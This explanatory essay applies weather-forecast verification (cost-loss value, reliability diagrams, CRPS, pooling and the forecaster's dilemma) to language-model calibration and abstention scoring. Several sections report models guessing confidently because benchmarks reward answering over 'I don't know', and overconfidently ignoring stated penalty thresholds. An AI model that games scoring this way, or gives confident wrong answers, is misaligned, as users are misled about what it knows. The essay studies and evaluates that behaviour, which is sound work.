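value = (baseline expense − expense with the forecast) / (baseline expense − expense with a perfect forecast)

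This is a skill score in money. Take the rain forecaster from the previous section, who said 20% on 60 days, with rain on 12 of them, and 80% on 40 days, with rain on 28. Here is what four users would spend over the 100 days, in units of L:

| C/L | Base rate only | These forecasts | Perfect forecasts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 0.40 |
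| 0.75 | 40 | 42 | 30 | −0.20 |

The first user gains nothing, because even a 20% forecast is above her threshold and she protects every day. The last user loses money because he protects on the "80%" days, and it rained on only 70% of them, which isn't enough to justify his costs. This forecaster's expected calibration error was just 4 percentage points, and nearly all of the harm falls on users whose thresholds lie between 70% and 80%.

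If users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and their losses are equal, their combined savings are 23% of what perfect forecasts would save, the same as the forecaster's Brier skill score. Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy with proving the general result in 1966. But real users' ratios may not be spread evenly. In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson expects many users to have low ratios when the weather is dangerous, because the possible loss is so large. These users can gain a lot from a bigger ensemble (a set of forecasts for the same time that together represent the uncertainty), even where the Brier skill score barely improves.

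A single yes-or-no forecast is useful to fewer people than a probability forecast. Palmer and Richardson examined forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day over Europe in summer 2014. The European forecasting centre's best single forecast had no value to users with high or low cost-loss ratios. The centre's ensemble, which supplied probabilities, was valuable to a much wider range of users.

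### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models give them no reason to decline. A correct answer usually earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering gives the higher expected score however small q is. For example, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average.

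Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks.

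This is good evidence about incentives, and developers do choose between models partly by their benchmark scores. But it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those incentives. Kalai and colleagues also say that models guess because they learn rare facts poorly.

Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

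q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q > t. A threshold of 0.5 means a deduction of 1, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the deduction at 0.75 as 2.)

This is the cost-loss rule, with abstaining as the protection. Abstaining always scores 1 point less than a correct answer, so C = 1. A wrong answer loses that point plus the deduction, so L = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t). The model should therefore decline when its chance of being wrong exceeds C/L = 1 − t. At t = 0.75, L is 4, so it should decline when the chance of an error is above 25%.

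Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. The SAT and other standardized exams once had them. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal to state the threshold in the prompt, and to do this in mainstream benchmarks instead of building more specialized tests of hallucination.

### One threshold or all of them

An evaluator could instead ask the model for a probability p that its answer is correct, then apply any threshold t afterwards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent scoring in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Answering wrongly then loses t compared with abstaining, and declining to give a correct answer loses 1 − t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is p²/2 if the answer was wrong and (1 − p)²/2 if it was right, which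 is half the Brier score.

A test at one threshold therefore measures much less than the Brier score does. If a model can't distinguish its 80% answers from its 99% answers, the Brier score would penalize it, but a test at t = 0.75 would not, because the model should give both kinds of answer at that threshold.

But the Brier score has a serious weakness when the model supplies the answer as well as the probability. A model that always answers wrongly and says "0% confident" gets a perfect score. The 2026 paper makes the same objection to calibration error. Threshold scoring avoids the problem by giving points for correct answers. Its average over all thresholds works out at

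(1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2

so the model that is always wrong gets 0.5, the same as one that always abstains, and a model that is always right and fully confident gets 1.

Threshold tests also work without a stated probability. Kalai and colleagues call answering appropriately at every threshold "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across values of t.

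### Who sets the threshold

The 2025 paper concedes that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users. It suggests that benchmarks can state somewhat arbitrary, or even random, thresholds. This is reasonable for testing because one model could in principle be best at every threshold. But the 2026 paper acknowledges that people rarely state a threshold in ordinary use.

Suppose a model's best answer is that some roof tiles contain no asbestos, and it is 70% likely to be right. A curious homeowner might want that answer, but one who is about to drill into the tiles should have them tested. With a default threshold of 0.75, the model would withhold the answer from the curious homeowner. Lowering the default to 0.5 would Give the other homeowner an answer they shouldn't rely on. Giving both of them the probability would let each apply their own threshold, as the two fruit growers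 do, provided the 70% is calibrated.

Some evaluators deliberately hide the penalty from the systems they test. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), for example, tests products that search documents before answering and deducts 4 points per error (a threshold of 0.8). Hiding the penalty lets the test measure how the products behave by default, but not whether they would adjust if they were told about it.

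### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with stated thresholds on 4,326 short factual questions. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. With a deduction of 1 for each error, telling the models the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at deductions of 3 and 9, all four models were still so overconfident that they scored below zero, and would have done better by declining every question.

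The wording of a prompt can affect abstention more than the confidence threshold it states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B at thresholds under 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a better one. According to a summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), even GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although the questions had four options and a random guess would have had a 25% chance of being correct.

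Moon's own experiments are the most direct test of compliance, although they cover only open models, and the main ones have 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Without that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, even though it had plenty of room to rise. With the line, abstention had little room to rise and fell by 0.8 points. On average, models declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one.

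These models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Moon also showed them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1.

An evaluator can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead of leaving that step to the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used graded questions to convert the reply into a calibrated probability, and applied the threshold separately. The share of questions answered then fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Weather forecasting is similar in that the forecaster supplies the probability and somebody else decides what to do. But Moon's method depends heavily on the calibration data. When Moon calibrated on one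 set of trivia questions and tested on another, the result at 0.75 was worse than declining every question.

Training can help a model respond to a stated confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that an earlier attempt had failed partly because its training method rescaled the rewards within each batch of sampled answers, which usually cancelled the difference between large and small penalties. After they removed the rescaling and limited the largest penalties, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target went from 0.1 to 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

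### What happens to the rankings

Penalizing errors can change which model looks best. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scored 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining, scaled to run from −100 to 100. The prompt told models that abstaining was better than being wrong, but didn't give the point values. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly but came first, with a score of 4.8, because it made fewer errors. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question.

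Scores have risen a great deal since then. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. For Claude 4.1 Opus, that share was about half. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher than Opus because it knows more, and it seems to be no better at declining when it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was no higher than 66%, so it answered at most about 12% of the questions wrongly.

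The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of failures that are wrong answers. It is a poor way to rank models on its own, because a model can get a low rate by hardly ever answering. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%.

Accuracy rankings can also reverse when every model has to guess. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the short factual questions. Without a stated rule, the older model, o4-mini, was correct 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was correct 16.0% of the time and wrong 20.8%. When both were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini lost the lead it had gained by guessing more often.

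### Long answers that are partly known

All these tests use questions with short answers. For longer answers, the 2025 paper suggests counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, while noting that degrees of error would be more natural. Counting any falsehood as an error quickly becomes impractical. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 60%. At t = 0.75, the model should decline to write it, even though each claim's probability is well above the threshold.

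Applying the threshold to each claim is more sensible, because the model can then leave out what it doubts and keep the rest. But it rewards padding with obvious facts, just as scoring by the percentage of correct claims does. With a deduction of 3 points for a false claim, a claim that is 99% likely to be true adds 0.96 points on average and one that is 76% likely adds 0.04. To prevent padding, the evaluator would have to decide beforehand which facts the answer should cover.

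A model can also give a less precise answer instead of declining. If it has low confidence that the roof tiles date from 1965, it can answer "the 1960s", which is more likely to be true and may be all the homeowner needs. Graders have no standard way to credit this. In AA-Omniscience, answering "25" when the reference answer is 24.8 counts as partially correct and earns 0, the same as declining.

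Recognizing an abstention takes judgment. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, the main grader, itself a language model, classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no explicit statement of abstention in their first sentence. A simpler grader that looked only for such a statement found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families.

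## What the archives of weather forecasts show

A threshold is useful only if the probability compared with it is calibrated. Weather services can check calibration better than almost anyone, because they have stored millions of forecasts along with the weather that followed. Their main tool is the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability.

### Reading a reliability diagram

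To draw the diagram, a verifier groups the forecasts by stated probability and works out how often the event happened in each group. Each group is plotted as a point, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecaster said, and a point above it means more often. Most diagrams also include a small bar chart showing how often the forecaster used each probability, since a point based on only ten forecasts is unreliable.

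If rain follows 25% of the "10%" forecasts and 75% of the "90%" forecasts, the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, which means the forecaster is overconfident. A line steeper than the diagonal means the forecaster is underconfident. A horizontal line means rain was equally common whatever the forecaster said, so the forecasts had no resolution.

Some diagrams have an extra line that separates forecasts that add skill from those that don't. In the Brier decomposition, a group of forecasts improves the score through its resolution term, (f_k − f)², and worsens it through its reliability term, (p_k − f_k)². The group therefore adds skill only if its observed frequency, f_k, is closer to the stated probability, p_k, than to the base rate, f. The extra line runs halfway between the diagonal and a horizontal line at the base rate.

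The 100 rain forecasts in the earlier example give one point on the diagonal, at 20%, and one below it, at 80%, because rain followed only 70% of the forecaster's "80%" forecasts. With a base rate of 40%, the boundary for an 80% forecast is an observed frequency of 60%. Her "80%" forecasts were too high, but they still added skill because 70% is above that boundary.

The 80% forecasts may not have been too high. There were only 40 of them, and if the true chance of rain was 80% each time, 28 or fewer of the days would be wet about 9% of the time. Every point on a reliability diagram is subject to this kind of random variation, which is greatest where there are few forecasts.

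### Replacing arbitrary bins

When forecasts can take any value, the verifier has to sort them into bins first. *Probability Verification*, a page from the US weather agency NOAA, uses ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how much this choice can matter. They took 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016 and drew a reliability diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike near 25%, which they attribute to overfitting. With 86 forecasts in 10 bins, an average bin holds fewer than nine, so one more wet day moves its point by over 11 percentage points.

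Their alternative is to fit a curve that never falls, as Loveday and colleagues do. The procedure sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome as its own estimate, 0% for dry and 100% for wet. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two and averages them, and it repeats this until the sequence never falls. Here is an invented example with six forecasts:

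| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | dry | wet | dry | dry | wet | wet |
| Fitted frequency | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The wet day with a 20% forecast comes before two dry days, so the procedure merges all three into one bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that no other binning would give better corrected forecasts, provided the rain frequency may not fall as the forecast probability rises. At Niamey, the procedure merged the European ensemble's forecasts between 17% and 38% into one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time. It merged those between 40% and 81% into another, where it rained 48% of the time.

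To allow for chance, analysts simulate outcomes as if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and redraw the reliability diagram many times. The range that contains 90% of the simulated values at each point forms a band around the diagonal. A curve inside the band is consistent with good calibration, although in a small sample it is also consistent with fairly bad calibration. The simulation treats the forecasts as independent, which they often aren't, because one storm can determine the outcomes of several.

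The assumption that frequencies never fall can also hide information in the forecasts. Forecaster D, who said 90% on days when rain was unlikely and 10% when it was likely, would come out as a flat line at 30%, as if the forecasts were uninformative. Such extreme cases are rare, but the archives contain milder ones.

### Human forecasters in St. Louis and Oklahoma City

The US National Weather Service introduced rain probabilities nationwide in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). Forecasters set these probabilities by judgment. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures.

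*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports the most informative experiment, because the same forecasters were well calibrated on one question and badly calibrated on another. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters in St. Louis produced 771 sets of forecasts. Each set included the average chance of measurable rain at a point in the metropolitan area and the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges spread over the area. Only the first was a kind of forecast they issued every day.

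| | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at an average point | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| Rain somewhere in the area | 24.0% | 33.2% |

The point forecasts were close to the observed frequencies at most probabilities, though slightly underconfident. The area forecasts were consistently too low. Rain somewhere in the area must be at least as likely as rain at any one gauge, yet in 59 sets the forecasters gave it a lower probability than they gave one of the gauges. In another 689, they gave it the same probability as the gauge where they thought rain was most likely. The 771 sets covered only 265 separate periods, so the effective sample is smaller than 771, but a gap of 9 percentage points is still large.

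A lack of feedback probably explains part of the gap. The weather service's official observation came from a single gauge, which can't record rain that falls elsewhere, so the forecasters had little chance to learn how often it rained somewhere in the area. They may also have confused the two kinds of probability, although Winkler and Murphy printed the definitions on every response sheet to prevent this. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official point definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred the area definition. Years of practice with one kind of probability did not make the 14 forecasters in the study calibrated on a closely related one. This is a reason to doubt that a language model calibrated on multiple-choice questions will also be calibrated on claims in its own prose, though such a small study can't settle that.

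Forecasts on television and in newspapers could be much worse. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, recorded forecasts for Oklahoma City over 14 months from three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service. Only two of the media sources gave rain probabilities for all seven days ahead, so the comparison with the weather service covers temperature alone. (Other sources used phrases such as "kind of crummy", which nobody could score.)

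The two sources' rain forecasts, compared on 321 days, had a strong dry bias. It rained after about 12% of their "0%" forecasts. At seven days ahead, it rained on 20% of the 140 days for which one source forecast 0%, and on 19% of the 117 days for which it forecast 20%. Across all seven lead times, rain was more common after this source's "0%" forecasts than after its "10%" forecasts. Its "0%" often seems to have meant little more than "no idea", a problem that a fit constrained never to decrease would hide by merging those two groups. By the seventh day, both sources did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

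No source was clearly best at forecasting temperature. One media source had the lowest average error in nine of the ten temperature forecasts (highs and lows for each of five days), but the highest in the tenth, the high four days ahead. For that high, it put more forecasts in the correct 5°F range than any other source, but it also made the most large errors. When a media source and the weather service differed by 5°F or more, each was closer about half the time. For highs from the second day on, the average of the five sources' forecasts was more accurate than any single source.

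### Thirteen million rain forecasts

The largest archive in this group is much more recent. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, matched 12.8 million rain probabilities with observations from 734 US stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They compared the National Weather Service with two private companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. These are the skill scores against the base rate for October to March:

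| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 6 | – | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 7 | – | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| 9 | – | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| 14 | – | – | −0.27 |

(CustomWeather's forecasts covered 24 hours and the others 12, so its scores aren't strictly comparable.)

The long-range scores were negative because the companies' forecasts varied too much for the little information they contained. Lack of knowledge alone wouldn't make them negative, since a forecaster who knows nothing about a day two weeks away can still score about zero by stating the base rate. At The Weather Channel, human forecasters adjusted the forecasts for the first six days but left the computer's forecasts for days seven to nine unchanged.

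Over the lead times at which the forecasts had skill, calibration hardly changed, while resolution fell steadily as lead time increased. This makes sense because a forecaster who becomes less certain can stay calibrated by moving their forecasts toward the base rate. A language model should be able to do the same on hard questions.

Bickel and colleagues also found most of the National Weather Service's warm-season probabilities outside a band that would contain 99% of calibrated forecasts. This is less serious than it sounds, because in an archive this large even trivial miscalibration falls outside the band. The band extends 2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/N) on either side of the stated probability p, where N is the number of forecasts. For forecasts of 30%, that is about 19 percentage points with 40 forecasts and 1.2 with 10,000. The formula also treats forecasts for neighboring stations as independent,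 which makes the band too narrow.

Some errors were not trivial, though. Three days ahead in the warm season, the weather service's average forecast chance of rain was 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the service's website, which never displayed 0% and rarely displayed 10%, so the researchers had to count a missing number as 0%, as they thought most users would.

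### Climatology, persistence and an old model

Climatology is a hard baseline to beat at long range, as the private companies found, but an easy one to beat a day ahead. For short forecasts, meteorologists often instead use persistence, which assumes that present conditions will continue.

Persistence is harder to beat than climatology when r, the correlation between today's departure from the seasonal normal temperature and the departure on the day being forecast, is above 0.5, and easier to beat when r is below 0.5. Climatology always forecasts a departure of zero, so its mean squared error is the variance of the departures, σ². Persistence forecasts today's departure, and its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r), which is 0.4σ² when r is 0.8 and 1.6σ² when r is 0.2. Multiplying today's departure by r gives a forecast with an error of σ²(1 − r²), which is never larger than either of the other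 two errors.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global forecasting systems, uses both baselines. The annual report *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) gives its results. For single forecasts of large-scale weather patterns, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of persistence. For ensembles, the baseline is climatology, and the score is usually the continuous ranked probability score. For temperature, this is the squared error of the forecast probability that the temperature will be below a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds. The result is in degrees, and for a single forecast without probabilities it equals the absolute error.

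One of the centre's headline measures is the share of ensemble temperature forecasts for which this score is worse than 5°C. That share fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. For wind speed, the share of large errors recently fell from just under 4% to 3%. Some of this improvement came from an upgrade in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the upgrade cut large temperature and wind errors by about 10% in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics and brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011.

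Comparing scores from different years is risky because some years have more predictable weather. To account for this, ECMWF uses another baseline, a set of forecasts made with the same fixed version of its model that produced ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. Because this version never changes, any change in its scores comes from the weather or the observations. When ECMWF's rain forecasts started getting worse in 2022, the ERA5 forecasts did too, so the model probably wasn't the cause. In the latest results, the average error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead fell below 150 km for the first time. But the ERA5 forecasts also improved, and Haiden and colleagues attribute the record partly to an unusually predictable season.

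A baseline can also make progress look larger than it is. In recent winters, ECMWF's temperature forecasts for three to four weeks ahead beat persistence by a wide margin, which was new. The main reason was that persistence had done badly, apparently because the northern hemisphere had no long spells of stationary weather.

Evaluators of language models could use an old model the way ECMWF uses ERA5. If a new model scores higher on this year's questions than its predecessor did on last year's, they could run the predecessor on the new questions. If the predecessor scores higher than it did last year, the questions have become easier. This works only if the old model is unchanged and can't look up answers that have appeared since.

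### False skill from pooling

A well-chosen baseline can still mislead if the verifier applies it to the wrong set of cases. The Joint Working Group's online guide, hosted by the Australian research centre CAWCR, warns that pooling unlike cases can exaggerate skill, and refers to examples by Hamill and Juras. For example, if it rains on 90% of days in a wet region and 10% in a dry one, a forecaster who states each region's base rate every day will appear skilful when equal numbers of forecasts from both regions are pooled and compared with the combined base rate.

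| | Forecaster's Brier score | Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet region | 0.09 | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Dry region | 0.09 | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The forecaster can't tell wetter days from drier ones in either region. The pooled score of 0.64 comes only from knowing which region is wetter, which anyone could look up.

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are on school geography, where a model gets 90% right, and half are on medieval law, where it gets 10% right. If the model attaches 90% confidence to every geography answer and 10% to every law answer, it has an expected calibration error of zero and a skill score of 0.64. Evaluators often also measure the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. That chance is 90% across the whole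 benchmark but 50% within either subject, the same as guessing.

Users can tell from the model's confidence that law is a weak subject, but the confidence doesn't help a historian who asks only about medieval law decide which answers to trust. To detect this problem, an evaluator can compute skill separately for each subject, using the model's accuracy in that subject as the baseline. Each subject then needs enough questions for a stable result.

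Bickel and colleagues ran this kind of check by splitting their archive into nine climate regions and two seasons. The National Weather Service's one-day skill in the cooler months ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 across regions, with a simple average of 0.44. The pooled figure was 0.47, so most of the skill did not come from pooling the regions.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasters who are graded only on the disasters that happened do best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma", and it arises because people naturally ask who predicted a disaster after it happens. On days when a disaster occurs, the Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability of disaster and a lower score is better. The best forecast for those days is therefore p = 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. A score that is strictly proper over all days is no longer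 proper if the grader counts only the days on which the event occurred.

Suppose floods happen on 20 of 1,000 days. A careful forecaster forecasts a 30% chance of flooding on 50 days, 15 of which have floods, and a 0.5% chance on the other 950, 5 of which have floods. An alarmist forecasts a 90% chance every day.

| | Brier score on the 20 flood days | Brier score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
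| Careful forecaster | 0.615 | 0.015 |
| Alarmist | 0.010 | 0.794 |

The alarmist looks far better after each flood and is nearly useless in practice, with 980 false alarms.

Collections of a chatbot's mistakes create the same problem. If every answer in the collection is wrong, the model that expresses the most doubt gets the best score, even if it expresses just as much doubt about its correct answers. Likewise, a monitoring system that flags every output will catch every failure in the collection. Such collections are useful for identifying what goes wrong, but they can't show whether a model's confidence is reliable.

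Verifiers can still focus on important cases if they select them by something known before the outcome. For example, they can grade only winter forecasts for coastal stations, only answers to medical questions, or only answers given with at least 90% confidence. ECMWF's measure for extreme winds avoids both the selection problem and the pooling problem. It defines extreme wind as wind above the 95th percentile of each station's record, so the base rate is about 5% everywhere, and it counts false alarms as well as hits.

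### How much credit scoring deserves

Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning to judge their own uncertainty. They forecast the same few quantities every day, and instruments record the outcome within hours or days without anyone having to interpret it. Nobody knows the outcome when forecasters issue a forecast, so they can't do well by remembering it.

The St. Louis experiment is some evidence that these conditions produce good calibration. The forecasters there did well on point probabilities and badly on area probabilities with the same resources, so better physics and faster computers can't explain the difference. But the two kinds of forecast differed in familiarity and difficulty as well as feedback, and Murphy and Winkler listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments. The Oklahoma City record suggests that having feedback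 available isn't enough. Rain followed about one in eight "0%" forecasts there, which anyone could have noticed in the airport's observations.

In *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht gives a history of weather forecasting in which scoring plays little part. Meteorologists proposed to measure the atmosphere as precisely as possible and use the laws of physics to calculate how it would change. Computers made this feasible, and from 1985 to 2020 the useful range of forecasts grew by about one day per decade. Recht considers calibration a much weaker achievement, since a forecaster can also achieve it by always giving the base rate. But he grants that calibration specifies what a forecaster means by a "chance of rain".

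The archives support much of this. Bickel and colleagues found that resolution added about ten times as much to the weather service's skill scores as miscalibration took away, so perfect recalibration would have helped only a little. ECMWF's 2024 upgrade also consisted largely of the changes Recht credits, such as using more temperature readings and representing land and cities better in the model.

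But ECMWF used scores to help decide what to put in that upgrade. Before launching it, the centre compared the new version with the old one on more than 400 ensemble forecasts and tuned some settings in response to the results. In ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, Matthieu Chevallier, the centre's head of forecast evaluation, calls evaluation "a key driver of our work". He has an interest in saying so, but the tuning supports his claim. Calibration depends on the archive even more directly because, as Recht himself explains, weather agencies use past outcomes to correct their ensembles' probabilities.

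Better physics and scoring therefore improved forecasts over the same period, and the archives can't be used to separate their effects. Separating them would require records from a weather service that spent decades improving its models without checking its forecasts, or from one that checked its forecasts carefully without improving its models. The archives show that people and computers can produce well-calibrated probabilities for a clearly defined event, but not that scoring alone would make a language model well calibrated, particularly if nobody checks its claims or its training data already included the test answers. Developers can test the effect of scoring more directly than meteorologists could, by training two copies of the same model and using a proper score as the reward for only one of them.

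## Tests of generative weather models

Meteorologists already evaluate generative models that forecast the weather. Google DeepMind's GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS take the current state of the atmosphere and some random noise, and produce one possible forecast. Running a model many times with different noise produces an ensemble of forecasts, much like asking a chatbot the same question several times. But the forecasts are numbers, such as the temperature and wind speed at each point on a grid, and meteorologists can later measure their errors using instrument readings.

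### Scoring an ensemble

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up squared errors over all possible thresholds, can also be calculated directly from an ensemble's members:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the observation. The second term, half the average distance between two draws, measures the forecast's spread and is subtracted from the first. Lower scores are better.

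If the three members of an ensemble forecast 16°C, 19°C and 25°C and the temperature turns out to be 22°C, their errors are 6, 3 and 3 degrees, an average of 4. The average difference between two members is also 4 degrees, taken over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, or 4 − 2 = 2°C.

The credit for spread may look like a reward for indecision, but without it an ensemble would do better by hiding its uncertainty. Suppose 16°C, 19°C and 25°C really are equally likely:

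| Ensemble | Average distance from outcome | Credit for spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16°C, 19°C and 25°C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 19°C three times | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The falsely certain ensemble has the smaller average distance, but the honest one has the better CRPS.

A small ensemble gets slightly too little credit for its spread, because the average includes each member paired with itself, at a distance of zero. The "fair" version of the CRPS uses only pairs of different members. In the example, the average distance between them is 6°C, so the credit is 3°C and the score is 1°C. The fair score estimates what the same model would score with an unlimited number of members.

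The CRPS doesn't show what is wrong with a poor ensemble, so forecasters also use simpler checks, such as the rank histogram. The verifier sorts the members, notes where the observation falls among them, and counts how often it lands in each position. With three members there are four positions, and 22°C falls in the third. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) describes a reliable forecast as one drawn from the same distribution as the observation. If a forecast is reliable, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance. A U shape means the observation falls outside the ensemble too often, so the spread is too small. A hump in the middle means the spread is too large, and a slope means the members are consistently too high or too low. With 50 members, the observation should fall outside their range in only about 4% of forecasts (2 in 51). An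 ensemble made of past years' weather would also pass this check, like the climatological forecaster in the earlier simulation.

Another check compares the ensemble's spread with its error. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the members' average variance divided by the mean squared error of the ensemble average. A result below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. For UK winter temperature forecasts, the Met Office's physics-based ensemble had a better ratio than AIFS-CRPS. It also had a better CRPS for the first four days, while AIFS-CRPS had the better score on the fifth.

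A weighted blend of the two beat both on all five days. The CRPS of a blend equals the weighted average of its components' scores, minus a term that grows as their forecasts differ more. Two days ahead, this term lowered the score by about 12% when AIFS-CRPS was blended with the Met Office ensemble, but by only about 9% when it was blended with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to AIFS-CRPS's training on ERA5, which ECMWF built with its physics-based model. Language models trained on much the same text may likewise share errors, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

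### The double penalty

GraphCast and other early machine-learning models produce a single forecast for each starting state, and their developers mostly trained them to minimize squared error. This encourages them to blur the weather. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two gauges, A or B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. Here are the expected squared errors, added over both gauges:

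| Forecast | Rain at A | Rain at B | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm at A | 20 mm | 0 mm | 400 |
| No storm | 0 mm | 0 mm | 400 |
| Blurred | 10 mm | 10 mm | 200 |

If the forecaster predicts a storm at A and it hits B, the error is 20² + 20² = 800. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the score counts both the false alarm at A and the miss at B. Predicting no storm gives an error of only 400. The blurred forecast has the best expected score, even though it predicts light rain at both gauges, which can't happen.

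Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short general proof. Let the weather vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast varies with standard deviation s and has correlation r with the weather. The expected squared error is then

s² + 1 − 2sr = (s − r)² + 1 − r²

The error is smallest when s = r. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast that varies 60% as much as the weather has an error of 0.64, while one that varies as much as the weather has an error of 0.80. Making forecasts less variable reduces the error more for quantities that are harder to predict.

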